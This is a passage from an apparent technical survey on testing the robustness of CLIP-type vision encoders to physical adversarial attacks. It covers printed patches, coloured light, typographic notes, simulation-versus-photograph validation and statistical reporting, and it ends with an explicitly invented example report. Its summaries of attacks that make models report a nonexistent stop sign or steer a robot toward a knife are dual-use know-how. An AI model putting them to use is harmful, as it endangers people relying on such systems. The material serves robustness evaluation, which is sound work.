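Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, attacked robots with a printed pattern lying on the table. They modelled the viewpoint with a homography, which sends a point (u, v) on a flat print to a point (x, y) in the photograph:

x = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

y = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃).

Only the ratios of the homography's nine numbers matter, so the four corners of the print determine them. The tester can therefore measure the homography easily by finding the corners in a photograph and solving for the matrix. Applying the matrix to the digital file gives it the same perspective as the photograph. Cloth needs a more flexible model. For patches worn on clothing, *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added a thin-plate spline, a smooth distortion controlled by a few movable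 points.

Huang and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how a digital colour will look after printing and photographing. A tester can do the same by printing and photographing a chart of a few hundred colours, fitting the network to some of them and checking it on the rest. The remaining error belongs in T as random variation. Athalye and colleagues used only random colour variation. The learned correction is more accurate for the printer, paper and light it was fitted to, but it may be badly wrong for others.

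EOT then covers whatever the tester can't measure in advance, such as small movements, noise and changes in brightness. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) also penalised colours that printers reproduce poorly, so that the attack depended less on an accurate colour model.

An attack can include all this and still be tested only digitally. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) computed "realistic" patches with EOT and simulated fabric creases, then used software to paste them into images. They reported success rates from 40% to almost 100% on four vision transformers. The patches also covered 30–60% of the picture, enough to hide much of the person that the model was meant to recognise. Testing an ordinary patch of the same size would show how much of the effect came from hiding the person.

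### Whole-image perturbations and visible patches

The attacks in the earlier sections change every pixel slightly, whereas a patch changes a small area, usually without any limit on the individual values. On a 224-pixel image, a patch covering 1% of the area contains about 1,500 values. If it changes each by 0.5, its L2 norm is about 19, three times the largest possible norm of a whole-image perturbation at 4/255. An encoder that resists one kind of attack may not resist the other, so a single robust accuracy figure can't describe both.

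Whole-image perturbations suit uploaded files, because the attacker controls every pixel. They also suit posters and screens that nearly fill the frame. From further away, the encoder receives too little detail. If the square crop of a photograph spans an angle φ, a print of width W at distance d covers about

224 · W / (2 · d · tan(φ/2))

of the encoder's 224 pixels. At two metres and 60 degrees, a 20 cm print covers only 19 pixels. A perturbation computed for the full 224 has almost no chance of surviving that, and the attacker can't alter the wall behind the print either.

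For an object in a room or street, the realistic attacks are patches, coloured objects, projected light and written words. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception* that physical attacks usually need much larger changes than digital ones, because the changes have to survive capture by the sensor. A tester should describe a patch by its size, position and permitted colours rather than by ε alone.

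### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Guo and colleagues computed patches on three CLIP encoders and used them to try to make GPT-4o and three other chat models report a stop sign that wasn't there. Each patch covered about 1% of the picture and changed pixel values by at most 16/255. They tested ten road scenes digitally, then printed the patches and photographed the scenes with a phone in varied light and from different viewpoints.

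Huang and colleagues tried to make a robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot by attacking GraspVLA, a model that turns pictures and instructions into movements.

Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, tested five object detectors, none of them a CLIP-type model, with printed patches meant to be detected as stop signs. They photographed the patches from a fixed distance at 15 angles between −70 and 70 degrees. Their study is useful here because it tests several attacks both in simulation and in photographs.

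| Test | Physical trials | Success in simulation | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, their own patch | 10 scenes, 4 models | 15 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Guo and colleagues, older attack (FOA) | 10 scenes, 4 models | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Huang and colleagues, bare pattern | 15 runs | 75.8% | 5 of 15 |
| Huang and colleagues, objects on the pattern | 50 runs for each of two patterns | 75.8% | 19 and 17 of 50 |
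| Ji, Fu and colleagues, classic patch | 15 angles | 5.5% | 0% |
| Ji, Fu and colleagues, NDDA patches made for many angles | 25 patches, 15 angles | 36.0% | 51.8% |
| Ji, Fu and colleagues, MAGIC patches made for many angles | 25 patches, 15 angles | 32.5% | 65.9% |

Guo and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, since both columns use the same scenes. Their patch succeeded about half as often after it was printed and photographed, even though they had used EOT. These patches also had to transfer from CLIP to other models, so the counts don't measure the robust accuracy of any CLIP encoder.

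The robot's figures are less comparable because the 75.8% is an average over simulated tasks in which the pattern could look like anything, while the printed patterns also had to look like ordinary pictures. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. The bare pattern disrupted at least one step of the robot's reasoning in 13 of 15 runs, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5.

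The last two rows show that simulation can also underestimate an attack. The simulated angles ran from −90 to 90 degrees, and at the extremes a flat patch is almost invisible. If the MAGIC patches never worked beyond 70 degrees, their simulated success within that range would be 32.5% × 180/140, or about 42%, still far below the 65.9% in the photographs. The rest of the gap may come partly from the background, since the photographs came from a single road and the simulation used six scenes, and partly from the selection of the 25 printed patches. The ranking also changed, with the best attack in simulation coming second in the photographs.

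A ranking of encoders may also change between simulated and physical tests. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked four CLIP-type models with a triangle of coloured light. On 300 images with simulated light, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did worst, falling from 93% to 11%, and EVA-CLIP's ViT-G/14 did best, falling from 98% to 36%. The researchers then shone a torch through coloured plastic onto real objects and filmed each for five to seven seconds. In these videos, the attack fooled EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP in a larger share of frames than OpenAI's model.

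The videos are selected examples, so they can't establish a new ranking. The ranking they suggest also has a plausible explanation unrelated to robustness. The search for a triangle stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. If an easily fooled encoder does this early, the search may end with a triangle that barely works and then fails on camera. Requiring every attack to succeed on most draws from T would remove this problem.

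Hu and colleagues tested versions of the same four encoders, adapted to infrared images, against a simulated cold patch worn by a person. OpenAI's model was again the weakest, with the attack succeeding 94% of the time. But MetaCLIP, the second weakest under coloured light, was the strongest, with a 34% attack success rate. How models rank under one physical attack is therefore poor evidence of how they rank under another.

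Their filming procedure is a useful model for tests of worn or moving objects. They filmed each scene for 80 to 90 seconds, at 6.2 to 11.0 metres indoors and 7.8 to 12.6 metres outdoors, and sampled three frames per second. This gives up to about 250 frames per scene, though neighbouring frames are very similar. They reused the digital patch in the physical test without recomputing it.

### Misleading words in the scene

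CLIP-type models learn to read some of the text in pictures, so if someone puts a note with the word "taxi" next to a clock, the model may label the picture "taxi". This typographic attack needs no gradients or access to the model, and photographing the note does little to stop it because the letters are large enough to read. The attack has no meaningful ε, so its results belong in a separate table.

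*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of objects beside handwritten notes, taken by nine people with different phones. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. Each photograph also has a clean version, with the writing painted over in the colour of the note, and a synthetic version, with the same words added in a computer font. The encoder chooses between two labels, the object and the misleading word, so guessing would score 50%.

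| Encoder and training data | Clean | Handwritten | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, DataComp-1B | 99.6% | 74.8% | 65.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CommonPool-XL | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
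| ViT-g/14, LAION-2B | 99.1% | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |

These ten encoders form 45 pairs. Of these, 41 rank in the same order on handwritten and synthetic text, three rank in the opposite order, and one is tied on handwritten text. The encoders in each reversed pair differ by at most about 4 points on either set. The simulation therefore ranks these encoders well, although it exaggerates the damage.

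The results for individual images show the same pattern. Averaged over the encoders with more than 90% clean accuracy, synthetic text caused misclassification of 43% of images and handwriting 31%. Synthetic text also caused misclassification of 95% of the images that were misclassified with handwriting. For chat models that accept pictures, handwriting was slightly more effective than synthetic text, so the simulation isn't a harsher test for every system built on an encoder.

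*Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the agreement between real and synthetic text as a reason to test a CLIP-based household robot with printed stickers. Researchers still use smaller datasets too. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) lists RTA-100 with 1,000 images, Disentangling with 171 and PAINT with 110. The same paper describes RTA-100 as a mix of synthetic and real attacks, so a tester who wants only photographs would need to check each file.

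### A small validation study

A tester comparing four encoders could start with 30 photographs that all four classify correctly. Each photograph needs five prints: one unattacked control and one with an EOT perturbation for each encoder. Photographing all 150 prints at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, in daylight and under a warm lamp, gives 900 photographs.

All prints should be made with the same printer and paper. Automatic image enhancement should be turned off, because it might change attacked and unattacked pictures differently. The photographs should be taken in random order, so that changing daylight doesn't affect one encoder's prints more than another's. Corner markers let software find the homography, but they must lie outside the area passed to the encoder. Any written labels must also lie outside it, since their text might affect CLIP's output.

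Every encoder then classifies all 900 photographs. For each encoder, the controls give C_T and the prints made for it give R_T. The other prints are used for the transfer check described earlier. Prints made for encoder A shouldn't fool encoder B more often than prints made for B do.

To compare the results with simulation, the tester computes the simulated score in two ways on the same 30 photographs. The first uses ordinary draws from T. For the second, the tester estimates the homography, colour gains, blur and noise of each real photograph and applies those values to the digital file. Suppose R_T is 20% with draws from T, 35% with the estimated values and 50% in the photographs. The difference between 20% and 35% comes from the ranges and probabilities in T. The difference between 35% and 50% comes from effects that the formulas leave out, or from errors in the estimates.

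The tester can also measure how much of a perturbation reached the sensor. Let p_a and p_c be aligned photographs of the attacked print and its control, and let q be the difference between the two that the simulation predicts. The surviving share is

s = (p_a − p_c) · q / ‖q‖².

An s of 1 means the perturbation arrived as predicted, and an s near 0 means it disappeared. Sensor noise has a random direction, so it hardly affects this measurement. Poor alignment and changes in exposure are the main sources of error.

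Finally, the tester ranks the encoders by simulated R_T and again by photographed R_T. Four encoders give only six pairs to compare, so the size of each gap matters as well as the order. The tester learns little about T if two encoders that are one point apart in simulation swap places in the photographs, but if two that are 20 points apart swap places, T or the attack has a serious fault.

### When simulation and photographs disagree

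The unattacked prints are the controls and should be checked first. If the encoders misclassify many more of them than of the simulated unattacked images, T is too mild or lacks an important effect. Straightening the photographs with the homography and scoring them again shows whether perspective is responsible. Correcting their colours and rescoring them shows whether colour changes from the printer and the lamp are responsible.

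If the controls match but the attack works less well in the photographs, something outside T is probably removing the perturbation, perhaps the printer's dots or the phone's noise filter. As with the withheld transformations, the tester should add the missing effect to T, recompute the perturbations and print them again before counting the higher accuracy as protection.

If an attack works better in the photographs than in the simulation, T is usually too harsh. Its ranges may be wider than those found in real conditions, or it may apply blur and noise more often than the camera does. The simulated robust accuracy is then too high, and a user who relies on it will underestimate the risk.

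When the accuracies differ but the encoders keep their order, as they mostly did with handwritten and synthetic text, T is good enough for choosing between those encoders under that attack. The accuracy figures should still come from the photographs. If large gaps between encoders change sign, the tester shouldn't use the simulated ranking to choose until they have found the cause.

Any change to T needs to be tested on a new set of prints, made from photographs that were not used in the correction. Otherwise T may fit the first 30 pictures, one printer and two lamps, but still be wrong for another camera.

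## Sample size, uncertainty and what to report

A three-point gap between two encoders can mean that one is more robust, or only that the test images happened to suit it. Before ranking encoders, the tester needs to know how much the scores would vary if the study were repeated with different images and random seeds.

### Images, draws and the standard error

The choice of test images is usually the largest source of random variation in the results. Drawing a different set of test angles and colours would also change the results slightly. Rerunning the attack changes them too, because its random starts and draws lead to a somewhat different perturbation.

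Let r_i be the probability that the model classifies attacked image i correctly on a new draw. For n images with m independent draws each, the variance of mean accuracy is

Var = V_b / n + V_w / (n·m).

V_b is the variance of r_i between images, and V_w is the average of r_i·(1 − r_i), which measures the variation between draws of the same image. The square root of Var is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The formula needs no extra term for the attack's randomness if each image gets its own random starts and draws, because an unlucky start raises that image's r_i and so adds to V_b.

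With 1,000 images and 20 draws per image, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points for encoder A, which the attack has a 50% chance of fooling on each draw for every image. The standard error is 1.6 points for encoder B, which the attack always fools on half the images and never on the rest, and more draws per image would not reduce it.

Real data can resemble either case. The table applies the formula to the averages and spreads that Athalye and colleagues measured for flat images.

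| Images | Draws per image | Standard error, unattacked images (70.0% correct) | Standard error, attacked images (96.4% given the target label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.45 points | 0.59 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.17 points | 0.19 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.15 points | 0.15 points |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.58 points | 0.09 points |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same split for language models that answer each question several times. According to Miller, repeats stop helping once V_w/m is well below V_b. A handful of draws is enough for the unattacked images. For the attacked images, V_w is 17 times V_b, so the first 20 draws make a large difference.

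Extra images take a lot of compute because each needs its own attack, but it would be a mistake to weaken the attack to compensate. Using four times as many images with a quarter of the attack effort on each would halve the standard error, from 1.6 points to 0.8 in B's case. But at the rate given earlier for the attacks by Sitawarin and colleagues, it would also raise measured accuracy by about 8 points, and the confidence interval would not account for that error.

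Each image should also have its own test draws, with the same draws used for every encoder. If all images share the same 20 draws, and accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of 7 points, the choice of draws alone gives the overall score a standard error of about 1.6 points, however many images there are.

### What an error bar covers

Published intervals often cover only some of the uncertainty. Sitawarin and colleagues report 6.34% ± 0.35 for their defence on Imagenette, but the ±0.35 reflects only variation across ten runs of the random system. The choice of the 1,000 images could by itself account for up to ±1.5 percentage points. *ATAC* reports 91.80% ± 0.09 on CIFAR-10 from three runs, and this interval also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of images. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeating a test on the same questions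 can't reveal the noise from choosing those questions.

Whether that matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The V_b term disappears for the fixed set. Some pairs of language models differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Someone choosing an encoder for future photographs needs the population accuracy.

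The images may also not be independent, for example if several show the same object or come from the same video. The tester can then group related images into clusters and compute

SE² = (1/n²) · Σ_c [ Σ_{i in c} (s_i − s̄) ]²,

where s_i is the score of image i and s̄ is the average score. Miller found that this raised the standard error by a factor of three on a reading test with several questions per passage. The alternative is to resample whole clusters at random many times and see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with groups of paraphrased questions, and cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

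Clustering greatly affects the uncertainty for printed images. In the validation study proposed earlier, R_T for each encoder comes from 180 photographs of only 30 pictures. If R_T is 50%, treating the photographs as independent gives a margin of ±7 points, but the correct margin is ±18 if each print either always works or never does. A study of that size can detect a serious fault in T but can't distinguish two similar encoders.

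*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a conference checklist with a sensible minimum to report for any error bar: which sources of variation it covers, how it was computed, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

### Scores near zero, and the adaptive tests of ATAC

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors fails near 0%, where it can include negative accuracies. If the model classifies none of 1,000 images correctly, it even has zero width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With p the measured share and z = 1.96, its limits are

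[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For 0 of 1,000, it runs from 0% to 0.4%.

*ATAC* doesn't state how many images its adaptive tests used, but the scores suggest 240 per dataset. In that case, the highest score under the "lure" attack, 15.83% on Caltech256, has an interval of 11.8% to 21.0%, and the lowest, 3.33% on the texture dataset DTD, has an interval of 1.7% to 6.4%. Three runs on 80 images would fit the scores equally well, and the interval for Caltech256 could then be as wide as 9% to 25%.

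The average over the six datasets, with 240 images from each, is more precise, at 7.7% ± 1.4. So chance can't explain the fall from about 80% under plain PGD. It could explain smaller differences, such as that between ATAC's scores on EuroSAT of 6.25% under "lure" and 9.17% under "avoid".

### Comparing two encoders on the same images

Suppose encoder P classifies 34% of 1,000 attacked images correctly and encoder Q 31%, with one draw per image. Treated as separate samples, the difference is 3.0 ± 4.1 points, which is compatible with Q being better. But both encoders faced the same images:

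| | Q right | Q wrong |
|---|---|---|
| P right | 250 | 90 |
| P wrong | 60 | 600 |

The 850 images on which they agree say nothing about which is better. With b = 90 images favouring P and c = 60 favouring Q, the standard error of the difference is

√( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n ) = 1.2 points,

so the difference is 3.0 ± 2.4. McNemar's test, which asks how often an even split would produce a result as lopsided as 90 to 60, gives p = 0.018. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides a Python library that computes this test, Wilson intervals and cluster resampling from a table of per-image results.

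With many draws per image, the tester computes the standard error of a comparison by taking the difference between the two encoders' accuracies on each image and dividing the standard deviation of these differences by √n. Extra draws help more here than for a single score, because pairing cancels the difficulty that the encoders share but leaves the noise between draws. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 10 points and each encoder has the V_w of the unattacked images above. If the two encoders' draw noise is independent, going from 1 draw to 20 cuts the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.4. Wang likewise found that in most comparisons of language models, noise between repeated answers was larger than noise from the choice of questions.

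Papers rarely publish per-image results, so readers usually can't calculate the paired standard error themselves. For language models, Wang found that it is usually close to √(p(1−p)/n), the ordinary standard error of one model. For P, this would give ±2.9. The rule is untested for CLIP-type models under attack, but it's a reasonable first guess for published tables.

Miller also gives a formula for planning. To detect a true difference δ in 80% of studies, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

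n = 7.85 · V_d / δ²

images, where V_d is the variance of the per-image differences. In the example, V_d is 0.149, so detecting 3 points takes 1,300 images. Without pairing, it would take 3,800. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 11,700 even with pairing, which few testers can afford with an EOT attack.

### Many encoders, budgets and transformations

Comparing five encoders in pairs takes ten tests. If all five were equally robust and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 0.05 level would be 40%. Holm's correction sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-value of 0.018 for P and Q would not be significant if it were the smallest of the ten, but would be if it were the largest and all the others were significant.

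Chandrahas applied this correction to nine language models tested on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, although by my calculation each would have been significant without the correction. Only the models' total scores were public, so a paired test was impossible. This is a good reason to publish results for each image.

A statistically significant difference at one budget may not hold at another. In the earlier ImageNet results, TeCoA-2 was slightly ahead of TeCoA-4 at 2/255 but well behind at 4/255, presumably because each encoder does best near its training budget. *ATAC* reports larger reversals. On Stanford Cars, ATAC scores 70.8% and R-TPT 20.8% at 4/255, but at 1/255 ATAC scores 27.1% and R-TPT 43.8%. However, ATAC's use of leaked labels makes its scores at larger budgets hard to trust.

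Other rankings are stable. Among 14 conventional networks listed by Wang, Luo and colleagues, only 3 of 91 pairs change order between PGD at 8/255 and AutoAttack at 4/255. In two of those pairs, the networks are less than 0.2 points apart under AutoAttack, so they are practically tied.

Nobody has published a comparable check across transformation distributions for CLIP-type encoders. The tester can run one by multiplying every range in T by a strength s, such as 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and recomputing the perturbations for each value. If two curves cross, the tester can check whether the lead changed by more than chance would explain by computing the change in P's lead over Q on each image and treating those values like any other paired differences.

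### Screening encoders with Structural Gradient Alignment

These runs are expensive, so a cheap way to choose which encoders deserve one would help. Wang, Luo and colleagues proposed Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA) in November 2026. It runs no attack. Its premise is that the gradient of a robust model follows the outlines of the objects in a picture, while that of a fragile model is scattered. For each image, SGA

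1. takes the model's own top prediction as the label and computes the gradient of the loss for each pixel value, once;
2. keeps only the signs of the gradient, sometimes dropping the smallest entries, and turns them into a grey picture;
3. smooths this picture and the photograph in the same way, finds the edges in both and keeps the strongest, for example the top 5%;
4. measures how well the two edge maps overlap.

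One of the SGA overlap measures is the Dice score, 2·|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|). If two maps each have 2,000 edge pixels and share 600, their Dice score is 0.3. The model's SGA score is the average over about ten unlabelled photographs, and a higher SGA score predicts more robustness.

Scoring seven CLIP-type encoders took about 20 seconds on one GPU, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours for 1,000 images on a single conventional network. Across 38 systems in four groups, SGA ordered 83.7% of pairs the same way as PGD, compared with 50% for guessing. A calibrated version reached 85.4%, but its calibration used the known PGD order of all but one of the models in the group.

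For the CLIP-type group alone, agreement was lower, at 80% with face photographs and 77% with pictures of places. That means four or five of the 21 pairs were ranked wrongly. Most of the errors involve one encoder, a ViT-L/14 trained with TeCoA at 4/255. It ranks first of the seven under PGD but usually fifth under SGA, so a tester who kept only the top three under SGA would have thrown out the best encoder.

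Even if SGA's ranking agreed perfectly with the reference ranking, it would not account for the camera's transformations. The reference ranking comes from 50-step PGD with one start on untransformed images, and SGA also computes its gradient on an untransformed image, so neither depends on T. Two encoders with the same SGA score could therefore differ greatly in how much of a perturbation survives rotation. The camera may even give less protection to the encoders that SGA favours, because a gradient that follows outlines is probably smoother than a scattered one, and smooth perturbations survive resampling better. This is speculation, and testing it would require EOT results for a group of encoders.

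I would screen with a short EOT attack instead. With 20 steps, 5 draws, one start and 200 images, it needs 20,000 passes, or 40 seconds per encoder at the speed assumed earlier. Apart from chance, a weak attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, so if it reduces an encoder's robust accuracy to 5%, the tester can safely drop that encoder. A low SGA score is not enough to safely rule an encoder out.

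### A report template, filled in with an invented study

**Everything in this subsection is invented**, including encoders P and Q and the attack results. The study continues the 34% and 31% example, now with 100 test draws per image.

In this invented example of a main result, P classified 34.0% of attacked images correctly and Q classified 31.0%, at a budget of 4/255 and through T. The difference is 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 5.1. Both scores are upper limits, so a stronger attack on P could reverse the order.

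| Invented accuracies, in % | P | Q | P − Q, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no transformations (C) | 72.0 ± 2.8 | 70.0 ± 2.8 | +2.0 ± 2.5 |
| Clean, transformed (C_T) | 66.0 ± 2.4 | 61.0 ± 2.4 | +5.0 ± 1.9 |
| Attacked, no transformations (R) | 40.0 ± 3.0 | 43.0 ± 3.1 | −3.0 ± 2.4 |
| Attacked, transformed (R_T) | 34.0 ± 2.6 | 31.0 ± 2.6 | +3.0 ± 2.1 |
| Interaction | 0.0 | −3.0 | +3.0 ± 3.8 |

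Q would have scored higher in a test on fixed images, but P scores higher through the camera. P leads there because the transformations alone lower its score by 6 points, compared with 9 for Q. P is no better at resisting the attack, which lowers its score by 32 points through the camera and Q's by 30.

| Budget (invented, full T) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0% | 61.0% |
| 1/255 | 59.1% | 54.8% |
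| 2/255 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 4/255 | 34.0% | 31.0% |
| 8/255 | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| 128/255, 100 images | 0% | 0% |

| Strength of T (invented, 4/255) | P, clean | Q, clean | P, attacked | Q, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 70.4% | 67.2% | 38.1% | 37.9% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 31.0% |
| 1.5 | 59.3% | 51.6% | 28.6% | 23.8% |

The ranking at 8/255 is uncertain because the paired difference is −1.4 ± 1.6. It is clearer that P's lead grows with the strength of T, by 6.0 ± 2.9 points from strength 0 to strength 1.

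| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | has the weights, knows T but not the draw; any wrong label counts |
| Images | 1,000 from ImageNet, one per class, cropped to 672 pixels; file list published |
| T at strength 1 | rotation up to 10°, each colour channel × 0.9–1.1, noise with a standard deviation up to 0.02; code and sampled values published |
| Budget | 4/255 on the 672-pixel image, before T |
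| Attack | EOT with cross-entropy (factor 10) and capped margin, the stronger kept per image; 20 draws, 3 restarts |
| Steps | 200 for P, 400 for Q |
| Effect of doubling steps, draws or restarts | at most 0.4 points |
| Same fixed draw for attack and test | P 30.5%, Q 27.8% |
| Withheld transformations (JPEG, motion blur) | P 37.2%, Q 34.9% |
| Each transformation alone (rotation; colour; noise) | P 36.1%, 39.6%, 38.8%; Q 34.7%, 42.5%, 41.0% |
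| Intervals | 95%, from variation between images; paired for differences |
| Comparison chosen in advance | R_T at 4/255; all others exploratory |
| Not tested | printed images, patches, other values of T |

The last part of the report is the computing cost, in forward and backward passes through the encoder.

| Run (invented) | Million passes |
|---|---|
| Choosing the settings, on 300 other images | 169.2 |
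| Main run | 72.0 |
| No transformations | 3.6 |
| Budgets of 1, 2 and 8/255 | 216.0 |
| Strengths of 0.5 and 1.5 | 144.0 |
| Each transformation alone | 216.0 |
| Budget of 128/255, on 100 images | 7.2 |
| Total | 828.0 |

At 500 passes per second, this takes 460 GPU-hours, including 40 for the main run. A tester with less time could compute the two curves and the single-transformation runs on 250 of the images. That would save more than half of the total, but the intervals for those runs would be twice as wide.
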